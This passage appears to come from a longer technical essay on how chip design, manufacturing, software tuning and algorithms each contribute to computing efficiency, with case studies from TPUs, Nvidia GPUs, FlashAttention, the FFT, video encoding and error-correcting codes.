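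*The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy, 2019) reports that processor performance grew 1.4-fold a year for over 40 years, or about a millionfold in total. Clock rates rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz over the period, a factor of about 1,300, which is more than half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Energy efficiency improved even faster. According to Electronic Design's *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (2016), it doubled about every 1.6 years from the mid-1940s to 2000, a gain of more than ten billionfold.

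Voltage could not keep falling. Transistors leak current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage at which they switch on makes the leakage rise steeply. By the mid-2000s supply voltages had stalled at around one volt. If the voltage stays fixed, each transistor uses about as much power after the same 30% shrink as it did before (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1), so a chip with twice as many transistors draws twice the power and soon produces heat faster than it can be removed. Designers stopped raising clock rates and put several processor cores on each chip instead.

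Moore's law continued after Dennard scaling ended, so chips kept gaining transistors but could not run them all at full speed at once. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. This made specialised circuits much more attractive, because chips had plenty of area but limited power. *Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026) attributes the past decade's opportunities for specialisation to denser transistors and voltages that stopped falling.

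### Where a chip's energy goes

The best-known table of chip energy use is in Horowitz's *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014). It gives rough values in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for chips with 45-nanometre technology.

| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit whole numbers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit whole numbers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 8-bit whole numbers | 0.2 |
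| Add two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 0.9 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 64 bits from a small on-chip memory | 10 |
| Carry out a whole "add" instruction on a general-purpose processor | about 70 |
| Read 64 bits from main memory | 1,300–2,600 |

An ordinary processor uses about 70 pJ to carry out an addition that itself takes 0.1 pJ. The rest of the energy goes to fetching the instruction, decoding it, finding the numbers and keeping track of the instructions in progress. Reading the numbers from main memory takes far more energy still.

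A rough calculation with these figures shows how specialisation saves energy. A neural network mostly multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results. Suppose a general-purpose processor does this with 32-bit floating-point numbers, performs one multiplication and addition per instruction, and reads each weight from main memory every time it is used. An engineer makes three changes. Each instruction now triggers 128 multiplications and additions, the numbers shrink to 8 bits (with a 32-bit running total), and the chip uses each weight for 200 different inputs before fetching the next.

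| Energy per multiplication and addition (pJ) | Instruction | Arithmetic | Reading the weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 4.6 | 650 | 725 |
| 128 operations per instruction | 0.5 | 4.6 | 650 | 655 |
| 8-bit numbers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 163 | 163 |
| Each weight used 200 times | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The total falls more than 400-fold, and only a small part of that comes from the arithmetic. The amount each change saves again depends on the order. Cutting the instruction overhead first saves only 10%, because memory still accounts for most of the total, but cutting it after reusing the weights saves about 90% of what remains. A general-purpose processor can also reuse weights if the programmer arranges the work well, so not all of the 400-fold gain requires a special chip. The calculation also leaves out the movement of numbers around the chip.

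Newer chips use less energy for both arithmetic and memory access, but memory access still uses far more. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit floating-point operation and about 5 pJ for each bit read from main memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 530 16-bit operations.

### Google's first Tensor Processing Unit

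In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size to run the speech-recognition networks. The company designed, built and installed an ASIC for the job, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compares the TPU with the CPUs and GPUs Google was using at the same time.

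The TPU applies all three savings. Its main part is a grid of 256 × 256 small units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total. The weights stay in the grid while the inputs pass from one unit to the next, so the chip gets many uses out of every number it reads. It has only about a dozen instructions, and one of them can keep the grid busy for thousands of clock cycles. Control circuits take up 2% of the chip.

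This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of design, because it holds manufacturing almost constant. The TPU and the Nvidia K80 GPU both used a 28-nanometre process. The Intel Haswell CPU had the advantage of a denser 22-nanometre process, and its chip was at least twice as large as the TPU. Jouppi and colleagues ran six networks that represented 95% of the demand for neural-network inference in Google's data centres.

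| Measure | TPU compared with CPU | TPU compared with GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, six networks counted equally | 14.5× | 13.2× |
| Speed per chip, weighted by actual use | 29.2× | 15.3× |
| Performance per watt, whole server | 17–34× | 14–16× |
| Performance per watt, without the host CPU | 41–83× | 25–29× |

The gain varied widely between networks. On one image network the TPU was 71 times faster than the CPU, while on one LSTM it was only 1.2 times faster, the same speed as the GPU. On four of the six networks, the TPU spent much of its time waiting for weights from memory. In Jouppi and colleagues' simulations, quadrupling the memory speed tripled average performance, while quadrupling the clock rate made little difference.

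Part of the TPU's advantage came from its predictable timing. The developers of one network required 99% of answers to arrive within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the CPU and GPU had to process requests in small groups and reached about 40% of their maximum output, while the TPU reached 80%. The gap would have been smaller for work with no deadline, such as processing images overnight.

Google was assessing its own chip, and some of its choices favoured the TPU. The K80 was not Nvidia's newest design, Google ran it without its faster clock setting, and it had no special support for 8-bit numbers. The TPU was also inefficient at low load, drawing 88% of its full power at 10% load on one network. These caveats don't come close to explaining a 13-fold difference in speed, so the comparison is strong evidence that matching a chip's design to its task can give a roughly tenfold gain without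 better manufacturing. But that gain came from switching to a different kind of chip, and designers may not be able to repeat it every few years.

### Nvidia's account of a thousandfold gain

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reports that design improvements continued. In a 2023 talk, its chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave peak inference speeds for single Nvidia GPUs. The K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 trillion operations a second, and the H100 of 2022 could do 4,000 trillion. The slides for the talk, NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), divide this thousandfold gain into factors.

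| Source of the gain | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% |

The first factor reflects the move from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers. The circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplication needs about a sixteenth as much as a 32-bit one. Complex instructions do many multiplications at once, which spreads the overhead of each instruction across them. Dally has put that overhead at about 30 pJ on a GPU, while the arithmetic itself takes 1.5 pJ for a single 16-bit multiplication and addition and 110 pJ for an instruction that does 64 of them. The total energy per multiplication and addition therefore falls from 31.5 pJ to about 2.2 pJ, a factor of 14, close to the 12.5 on the slide. Sparsity means skipping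 multiplications by zero, which the H100 can do if developers have set half of the weights to zero in a regular pattern.

The table is Nvidia's account of its own work. The thousandfold figure compares 32-bit operations on the old chip with 8-bit operations on the new one, and it includes multiplications that the new chip skips. It is not a measured speed-up on any fixed task. Without the skipped multiplications, the gain is about 500-fold. If an 8-bit operation also counts as only a quarter of a 32-bit one, the gain is about 127-fold. The chips also differ in size and power. The K20X draws up to 235 watts and the H100 up to 700, so even by Nvidia's generous count, the gain per joule is about 340-fold.

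The small factor for manufacturing covers both smaller transistors and higher clock rates, according to The Next Platform, a trade publication. But the H100 has about 80 billion transistors, compared with about 7 billion in the K20X, and the H100's clock is more than twice as fast. Multiplying the two ratios gives a factor of about 27, which would be nearly half of a thousandfold gain on a logarithmic scale. Nvidia can reasonably reply that extra transistors do nothing until somebody designs useful circuits with them, and that a chip can't run them all at full power. Still, those circuits would not have fit on a chip from 2012, so it seems wrong to credit design with nearly all of their effect.

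More recent claims have the same problem. *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), an online summary of another talk by Dally, gives a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years. Part of that gain comes from 4-bit numbers and from packages that hold more than one piece of silicon. A package with two chips may well be twice as fast as one chip, but that is an increase in scale, even if the buyer calls the package a single GPU.

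### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, measured the contribution of transistors first and treated design as whatever was left. They collected the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and fitted a model that predicts a chip's potential from its manufacturing process, area, clock rate and power limit. For any specialised chip, they then calculated

**chip specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the transistors**

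If a new chip is 12 times faster than an old one and its transistors should have made it 10 times faster, the return is 1.2.

The clearest example is Bitcoin mining, in which computers race to solve a puzzle by repeating one fixed calculation. Between 2012 and 2016, the speed of mining ASICs per square millimetre of chip rose 510-fold. Better transistors contributed a factor of 307 and better design a factor of 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, transistors account for 92% of the gain.

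The measured gain depends heavily on the starting point. The best mining ASIC was about 600,000 times faster per square millimetre than an ordinary CPU, but only about 600 times faster than the earliest ASIC. The earliest ASIC was therefore already roughly 1,000 times faster than the CPU by this measure, and most of that difference must come from specialisation. Fuchs and Wentzlaff conclude that a new type of chip brings a large gain once, after which further progress depends mainly on transistors.

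Progress in chip design was slow in established fields. In five benchmark tests based on three video games, GPUs became 4 to 6 times faster over about six years, but the specialisation return ranged from 0.95 to 1.44. Video-decoding chips became up to 64 times faster, but by this measure none of the gain came from design. Design contributed more in a newer field, running the image classifier AlexNet on FPGAs. Performance there rose about 24-fold within a few years and the specialisation return rose up to 6-fold, partly because some engineers used better algorithms for the same network.

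That exception shows a weakness in the method. The return is the gain left over after accounting for transistors, so it includes better algorithms and programming tools as well as better circuits, along with any error in the transistor model. The method also credits transistors with the gains from parallelism, even though someone has to design the parallel circuits. Nvidia's breakdown tends to credit design instead. Both approaches are defensible, because the gain required more transistors and a design able to use them, but the choice between them greatly changes the shares.

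AI chips between 2012 and 2022 probably resembled the FPGA case more than the Bitcoin one. Nvidia started with a chip designed largely for graphics and scientific computing, so it could still make the large, one-time gains that come from matching a design to its task. It is less clear how long such gains can continue. Fuchs and Wentzlaff predicted that once transistors stopped shrinking at 5 nanometres, neural networks on FPGAs would become only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster than the best they had seen. Manufacturers have since gone below 5 nanometres, so the predicted stopping point was wrong, but the argument about diminishing returns doesn't depend on exactly when shrinking stops.

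### Better chips and more chips since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance an average dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The measure multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. The estimate relies on peak speeds from specification sheets. For Google's and Amazon's chips, it uses roughly what the companies pay their manufacturers, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin.

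Energy efficiency has improved at a similar or slightly lower rate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives roughly 40% a year for leading chips, but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, or 29% a year. In its example, Nvidia's B200 (2024) does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), which implies about 32% a year. A range of 30–40% seems safest.

These rates are far below the growth in total computing capacity, which also depends on how many chips people buy. In Epoch AI's sales table, the computing power of the chips sold per quarter rose about 6.6-fold between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Spending rose 2.7-fold and performance per dollar 2.5-fold, so they contributed about equally. For the largest training runs, spending accounts for more of the growth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for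 leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 and training costs 3.5-fold, which leaves a factor of about 1.4 a year for cheaper computation.

The computing power sold each quarter has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, ships in large numbers.

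Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, about 1.8 times the growth in raw computing capacity. An agent produces its output one token at a time and must read a large part of the model's weights from memory for each token, so memory speed and the links between chips often limit its speed, much as they did for most of the networks on the first TPU. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, introduced an index of inference performance for this reason. Chip designers have been improving the parts that limit this kind of work, and a trend in FLOP per dollar doesn't measure those improvements.

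### Matrix multiplication from Python to tuned code

Some large gains don't fit the division into hardware and algorithms. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers on one computer with 18 processor cores. They started with a few lines of Python, a popular and convenient language, and improved the program in steps.

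| Version of the program | Time (seconds) | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | – |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8× |
| C | 543 | 4.4× |
| C on all 18 cores | 69.8 | 7.8× |
| Work divided into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.80 | 18.4× |
| SIMD instructions chosen by the compiler | 1.10 | 3.5× |
| SIMD instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 | 2.7× |

The last version is almost 63,000 times faster than the first, although every version does the same roughly 137 billion additions and multiplications. Python is slow because it interprets each operation while the program runs, whereas a compiler translates C into machine instructions in advance. The 18.4-fold gain comes from using each number several times while it is in fast memory near the processor.

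Leiserson and colleagues call this software performance engineering and treat it separately from new algorithms. It isn't hardware progress, because the chip never changed, nor is it algorithmic progress, if that means needing less computation. By contrast, Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies matrices using seven multiplications of half-sized matrices instead of eight, which reduces the arithmetic by at most 12.5% each time a program applies it.

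Even so, the speed-up depends on hardware. The steps that use extra cores and SIMD instructions contribute a factor of about 74, or 39% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and would not have sped up the program on a chip without those features. Chip designers had already provided this capacity, but the Python program used almost none of it.

The example is weak evidence about the efficiency of leading AI systems, because AI researchers may write in Python, but the heavy arithmetic runs in libraries that specialists have already tuned. Only someone who starts with very wasteful code can get a 63,000-fold gain. Leiserson and colleagues' best version reached about 40% of the chip's peak speed, so further tuning could have made it at most about 2.5 times faster with the same arithmetic.

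### Low-precision numbers

The gains from shorter number formats, which appear in Nvidia's table as a hardware improvement, also depend on changes to the training algorithm. A 16-bit number can't represent values as small as a 32-bit one can, and many of the corrections to the weights during training are tiny. If they round to zero, the network stops learning properly. In *Mixed Precision Training*, Micikevicius and colleagues (2017) solved this by multiplying the loss by a large constant before calculating the corrections, then dividing the corrections by the same constant. They also added the corrections to a 32-bit copy of the weights. With these changes, networks trained mostly in 16 bits matched the accuracy of networks trained in 32 bits.

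Low precision is therefore co-design in a strict sense. Short formats can ruin the result unless the new methods are used, and those methods save memory but little arithmetic if the chip lacks suitable circuits. The benefit also varies by chip. Using 8-bit whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers doubled the Haswell CPU's peak speed but gave the K80 no gain. On the TPU, 8-bit calculations ran four times as fast as 16-bit ones. A four-run swap test of old and new chips with long and short formats would show a large gain that appears only when the new chip uses the short format.

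Most of this gain may already have happened. Epoch AI notes that common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can shrink little or no further. Number formats were the largest factor in Nvidia's breakdown, so the next thousandfold gain would have to come from other sources.

### FlashAttention

The Transformer uses an operation called attention, which compares every token in a text with every other. For a text of N tokens, this produces a table of N × N scores. A standard program writes the table to the GPU's main memory and reads it back to turn the scores into proportions. It then writes the proportions to memory and reads them again to compute the result, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of the operation.

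In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) avoided writing the table. Their program loads small blocks of the data into the fast memory on the chip and finishes all the work on one block before it loads the next. Turning scores into proportions normally requires the whole row, since the proportions have to add up to one. The program instead keeps a running maximum and a running total for each row and corrects its earlier results as it loads new blocks. The answer is mathematically the same. During training, the program recalculates the scores when it needs them again, because that takes less time than fetching them from memory.

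On an Nvidia A100 with a medium-sized language model, the data moved to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion FLOP. Attention therefore ran 5.7 times faster while using 13% more FLOP, so a study that measures algorithmic progress in FLOP would count this as a small step backwards. The effect on a whole training run is smaller because attention is only part of the work. Dao and colleagues trained the text model BERT-large 15% faster than the record at the time.

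FlashAttention is an algorithm in the ordinary sense and runs on chips that were already on sale, but its advantage comes from the large gap between those chips' arithmetic speed and memory speed. On a machine where memory was as fast as arithmetic, its extra 13% of arithmetic would make it slower. Its performance also depends closely on the particular chip. Shah and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, found that the second version used only 35% of the H100's peak speed, and they had to rewrite it around the chip's new features to make it 1.5 to 2 times faster. In the effective-compute identity, gains like this are best counted in the FLOP a dollar actually delivers, rather than the FLOP on the specification sheet.

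### The hardware lottery and the cost of specialisation

Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it fits existing hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. If so, an algorithm's success is not a pure measure of its quality. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the essential training method and the design of image-recognition networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks did not take over until GPUs, originally designed for video games, made them practical. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

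The Transformer may have had similar luck. It can process all the tokens of a training text at once, whereas an LSTM has to process them in order, which leaves much of a GPU idle. Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's 6.3-fold and 26-fold advantages in FLOP, so those figures don't include the gain from using the GPU more fully. The Transformer's advantage in time or money on a GPU was probably larger.

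Hooker's argument is hard to test because nobody knows how good the losing ideas would have become with chips designed for them. Successful algorithms also influence chip design, as when Google built the TPU for neural networks that had already proved useful. A more practical concern is that specialised chips make it expensive to switch to a different kind of algorithm. Hooker cites a cost of $30–80 million and two to three years to develop a new chip, and few people will spend that much money and time on an unproven algorithm.

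In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Thompson and Spanuth explain why more buyers now accept that cost. They report that the performance of general-purpose processors for a given price improved by 48% a year in 2000–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013. If a specialised chip starts out ten times better than a CPU, CPUs would catch up in about six years at the earlier rate but thirty at the later one. The slower rate gives the chip's owner much longer to recover the development cost, so specialisation pays even in smaller markets.

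Thompson and Spanuth think the shift to specialised chips reinforces itself. For decades, sales of general-purpose chips paid for better factories, better chips attracted more users, and everyone benefited from the same improvements. As large users such as AI companies switch to specialised chips, general-purpose chips bring in less money for further improvements, which gives others a reason to switch too. Tasks with too few users, or with calculations too irregular for specialised hardware, remain on general-purpose processors that improve slowly. Some small fields, such as robot motion planning, can still justify their own chip, but most software cannot.

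General-purpose hardware still matters for AI, and not only because of cost. Every TPU that Jouppi and colleagues tested needed a CPU to feed it. For one network, exchanging data with the CPU took 76% as long as the TPU's own calculations, and faster arithmetic on the TPU would not reduce the time spent on that exchange. If a specialized chip can speed up only 80% of a job, the whole job can run at most five times faster.

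Programmable chips also let people try ideas that the designers didn't anticipate. Dao and colleagues could write FlashAttention because programmers can control a GPU's fast memory. If the chip had used a fixed procedure for attention, they would have had to wait for a new one. The first TPU remained useful after the Transformer arrived because its designers had specialised it for matrix multiplication, which nearly all neural networks use, rather than for the particular networks of 2015. Nvidia's GPUs, which are specialised compared with a CPU but far more flexible than a mining ASIC, accounted for over 66% of AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google's TPU v6e offered more than twice the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's best chip in the sales table, partly because of how Epoch AI priced the TPU. Buyers who pay Nvidia's margin anyway presumably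 value the software written for its GPUs and the freedom to change algorithms later.

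## Case studies from signal processing

Signal processing is the branch of engineering that analyses, cleans up, compresses and transmits measurements such as sound, images and radio waves. In AI, the chips, algorithms and tasks have all changed together, but some signal processing tasks have stayed the same for more than sixty years. Engineers can count exactly how many multiplications a method needs. For a few tasks, mathematicians have also proved how good any method can be, so engineers can tell how much room for improvement is left.

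### The fast Fourier transform

A digital recording is a list of samples, which are measurements taken at regular intervals. The discrete Fourier transform turns N samples into N numbers that describe how strongly each frequency is present. Each output is a weighted sum of all the samples:

**X(k) = Σ x(n) × w^(kn), for n from 0 to N − 1**

Here x(n) is a sample, X(k) is the output for frequency k, and w is a complex number (a number with two components) whose Nth power is 1. Computing the sums directly takes N multiplications for each of N outputs, or N² in total.

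In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a much cheaper method, the fast Fourier transform (FFT). Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, notes that it runs in every MRI scanner and mobile phone. The method separates the even-numbered samples from the odd-numbered ones and transforms each half on its own. If E and O are the two half-length transforms, then

**X(k) = E(k) + w^k × O(k)**

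**X(k + N/2) = E(k) − w^k × O(k)**

The algorithm saves work by using each product twice. Both outputs use w^k × O(k) and differ only in whether the computer adds or subtracts it. Combining the halves therefore takes only N/2 multiplications.

With 1,024 samples, the direct method needs 1,048,576 multiplications. One split leaves two 512-sample transforms, plus 512 multiplications to combine them, for a total of 524,800. Splitting the halves again brings the total to 263,168. After ten splits, every piece is a single sample and needs no transform, so the only multiplications left are the 512 used for combining at each of the ten levels, or 5,120 in total. The general formula for N samples is (N/2) × log₂ N.

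| Samples | Direct method | FFT | Saving | Equivalent hardware doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.05 million | 5,120 | 205× | 7.7 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion | 10.5 million | 105,000× | 16.7 |

If hardware doubled in speed every two years, it would take about 15 years to match the smaller saving and 33 years to match the larger one. If it improved by 16% a year, the rate Koch and colleagues measured for their solver, it would take about 36 and 78 years, respectively. The FFT needs no special chip and gives the same answer as the direct method apart from rounding, so its gain is almost purely algorithmic.

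### The 2026 improvements and their practical value

For decades nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that takes about N(log N)^(1−ε) steps, with ε = 10⁻¹³. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) attributes the paper to an unreleased internal model. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result amazing but of "absolutely no practical value, for now". For a million samples, an improvement of this size would save about one operation in three trillion, and the whole FFT takes only about ten million multiplications.

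Cook also suggested that the tiny gap might widen, and it did within days. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists a computer-checked proof from 11 October that raised ε to about 10⁻³. Ignoring constant factors, that would save 0.3% at a million samples.

On 24 November OpenAI went much further, proving that the transform needs about N × √(log N) operations when computed by a linear circuit, in which every step adds two earlier values after multiplying each by a constant. The FFT is a circuit of this kind. For a million samples, the logarithm is roughly 20 and its square root roughly 4.5, so Maier puts the largest possible saving over the FFT at a factor of four to five, ignoring constant factors. That equals about two hardware doublings, compared with nearly 17 for the step from the direct method to the FFT.

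Even that saving may never appear in a real program, because a growth rate leaves out constant factors. Suppose an old method takes N × log₂ N steps to process N samples and a new one takes 100 × N × √(log₂ N). The new method takes fewer steps only when √(log₂ N) exceeds 100, which means more than 2^10,000 samples, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With a constant of 5 instead of 100, it would take fewer steps above about 33 million samples.

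The constant for OpenAI's November algorithm is unknown, since the paper gives neither a value for it nor a working program. The linear circuit model also leaves out the time spent moving data to and from memory, which Maier says takes up most of the running time of real FFT programs. Maier expects medical imaging, audio processing and numerical libraries to keep using the FFT. *What AI math is like* (2026) describes most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms as "galactic", meaning their constants are too large for the algorithms to be useful at any practical input size.

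The FFT is less efficient than simpler methods on small problems. *What AI math is like* shows how to use it to multiply 1234 by 5678. The computer treats each number as a list of digits, padded with zeros to a length of eight, and transforms both lists. It multiplies the transformed lists entry by entry, transforms the result back, rescales it and carries the tens. By the formula above, each of the three transforms takes 12 multiplications, and the products and rescaling add 16, for a total of 52. The method taught in schools takes 16. By the same count, the FFT starts to need fewer multiplications than the school method somewhere between 16 and 32 digits.

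Mathematicians judge these results differently. OpenAI's October papers included a similar algorithm for multiplying whole numbers, with ε initially about 10⁻⁵⁵. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called this an enormous improvement because, as n grows, it eventually exceeds all the gains made since 1971. Those earlier gains removed a factor of log log n, which is about 4 for numbers with a million binary digits. At that size, the new factor differs from 1 only in the 55th decimal place. Both descriptions are accurate, but an account of computing efficiency should include only the gain at realistic problem sizes. The November result would count as a 4.5-fold improvement at a million samples under the method of Sherry and Thompson's survey, which ignored constants, although nobody has a faster program.

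### Digital signal processors

Much of signal processing consists of sums of products. A digital filter that removes hiss from a recording, for example, computes each output as a weighted sum of the latest samples. With 64 weights and 48,000 samples a second, it does about 3 million multiplications and as many additions every second.

A simple general-purpose processor might use six instructions for each product: fetch the sample, fetch the weight, multiply them, add the result to the total, move on to the next pair and check whether to stop. A digital signal processor (DSP), a type of chip sold since about 1980, has a multiply-accumulate unit that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total in one step. Other circuits fetch the next pair and count the repetitions at the same time, so the DSP in this example would need a sixth as many steps for the same arithmetic. Each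 small unit in the grid of Google's TPU performs the same multiply-accumulate operation.

Narrower specialisation can give larger gains. *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2011) cites results from Tensilica, a company that sold processors to which customers could add their own instructions. Instructions designed by a software tool made signal-processing programs 1.2 to 3 times faster, while those designed by engineers made routines such as the FFT and encryption 40 to 300 times faster. These are the company's own figures for short routines, and a whole program would usually gain less.

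### Closing a 500-fold energy gap in video encoding

Hameed and colleagues studied why general-purpose chips waste so much energy. They chose a demanding task, compressing high-definition video in the H.264 format, and started with a design with four ordinary processor cores. This design used about 500 times as much energy per frame as an ASIC for the same task. They then customised the cores in stages and measured how much of the gap each stage closed.

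Successive frames of a video are usually similar, so an H.264 encoder divides each frame into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and looks for a close match to each block in an earlier frame. It can then store the position of the match and the small differences that remain, which takes far fewer bits than storing the block itself. Finding and refining the matches, which is called motion estimation, took 92% of the running time.

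The arithmetic units used only about a twentieth of the energy, and the rest was overhead. Hameed and colleagues first added features that many kinds of program could use: SIMD instructions, the ability for each core to issue two or three operations at once, and single instructions that replaced common sequences of operations. Energy use fell 10-fold but was still 50 times higher than the ASIC's. Even with more than ten operations per cycle, about 90% of the energy went to overhead, because adding or comparing small whole numbers takes so little energy.

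The next stage was to add circuits designed for particular parts of H.264. The circuit for motion estimation is a grid that compares all 256 pixels of a block in one cycle. The grid has its own storage, which can shift the comparison image by a pixel in any direction, so the processor doesn't have to fetch the same pixels again for every position. For motion estimation, energy efficiency and speed were 200 to 300 times better than at the start.

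| Stage | Energy compared with the ASIC | Gain | Log share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor cores | 500× | – | – |
| SIMD and other general features | 50× | 10× | 37% |
| Circuits designed for H.264 | about 3× | 16× | 45% |
| Remaining gap | – | 3× | 18% |

Some of the gain attributed to hardware also depended on new algorithms. The last step of H.264 encoding packs the results into as few bits as possible. It has to handle them one after another, so the general hardware features made it only 1.1 times faster. Hameed and colleagues rewrote the step's main loop and designed instructions for the new version, and together these changes made the step 17 times faster. Because the loop and the instructions were designed together, there is no natural way to divide the credit between them.

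An undated critique, *On "Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips"*, objects that the study did not compare the quality of the resulting videos. With x264, a leading software encoder, the best-quality setting takes nearly 100 times as much time and energy as the fastest. The critique also argues that Hameed and colleagues started from a poor encoder, and that the gains were exaggerated because its inefficient methods happened to suit special circuits.

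The objection to the quality comparison is strong and makes the final factor of 3 especially uncertain. The initial gap of 500 has better support. Hameed and colleagues also cite a highly tuned Intel encoder running on a Pentium 4, which used over 500 times as much energy as the ASIC even though it took shortcuts that made its compression 20% worse. That comparison is also rough, because it scales up results from a lower resolution.

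The result doesn't apply to every kind of program. Hameed and colleagues point out that floating-point operations take about ten times as much energy as the small integer operations in H.264, so overhead is a smaller share of the total and specialized circuits can save less. If a program spends most of its energy reading memory, an ASIC may use almost as much energy as an ordinary processor.

### Error-correcting codes and Shannon's limit

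Radio links and cables add noise to a signal, so transmitters send extra bits that help the receiver correct errors. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that there is a maximum rate at which any such scheme can work reliably. For the most commonly studied kind of noise, Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, give it as

**maximum rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)**

A channel with a bandwidth of one megahertz and a signal three times as strong as the noise can therefore carry at most 2 million bits a second. The same formula gives the least power needed to send data at a given rate. If bandwidth is unlimited, a transmitter that uses no code needs about 13 times this minimum to keep errors down to one bit in 100,000, so a code can cut the power needed by at most that factor.

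Shannon proved that good codes exist but did not provide a practical one. The codes in his proof assign a random string of bits to every possible message and approach the limit only when messages are long. MIT News notes that the codebook for thousand-bit messages would not fit on all the hard drives in the world. A receiver that compared the received signal with every entry would need about 2^1,000 comparisons.

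In a 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT, Robert Gallager found a way to decode messages without the work growing exponentially with their length. In Gallager's low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, each extra bit records whether the sum of a few message bits is even or odd. One extra bit might cover message bits 1, 2 and 4, and another might cover bits 3, 4 and 6. The receiver starts with a guess for each bit and an estimate of how reliable that guess is. If it is fairly sure of bits 1 and 2 and of the extra bit that covers them, it can work out bit 4, which then helps with bits 3 and 6. It repeats this process until the guesses stop changing. Each bit appears in only a few checks, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the message.

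Decoding was still far too much work for the computers of 1960. Suppose a code word has 2,000 bits, each bit takes part in three checks, and the receiver goes through 50 rounds. Passing estimates from bits to checks and back then takes 600,000 updates per code word. At a million bits a second, the receiver has to decode 500 code words every second, which takes 300 million updates.

Researchers largely forgot LDPC codes for more than thirty years. Costello and Forney think the technology of the 1960s and 1970s explains the early neglect, but they find it harder to explain why it lasted until the mid-1990s. In 1981 Michael Tanner pointed out that decoders of this type were well suited to parallel circuits on a chip, but other researchers overlooked that work too. So the lack of hardware explains only part of the delay.

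The history of turbo codes, a rival method, supports this. According to the National Academies, the best codes before 1993 needed more than twice the minimum power set by Shannon's limit. That year Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux presented turbo codes, which also improve their guesses in rounds and needed about 17% more power than the minimum, putting them within 0.7 decibels of the limit. In Costello and Forney's comparison, a turbo code took about as much work to decode as the code NASA used as its standard, but needed roughly 30% less power. A better idea produced this gain without a better chip, although Berrou, a professor of circuit design, had that idea while studying how to build an older decoder in silicon.

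The success of turbo codes led researchers to rediscover LDPC codes and improve them, mainly by letting some bits take part in more checks than others. *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (Chung, Forney and colleagues, 2001) presents an LDPC code whose theoretical performance is within 0.0045 decibels of Shannon's limit, which means it needs about 0.1% more power than the minimum. In a simulation with blocks of 10 million bits, another code from the paper needed about 0.9% more than the minimum. Ordinary applications use blocks of 1,000 to 10,000 bits and don't get as close.

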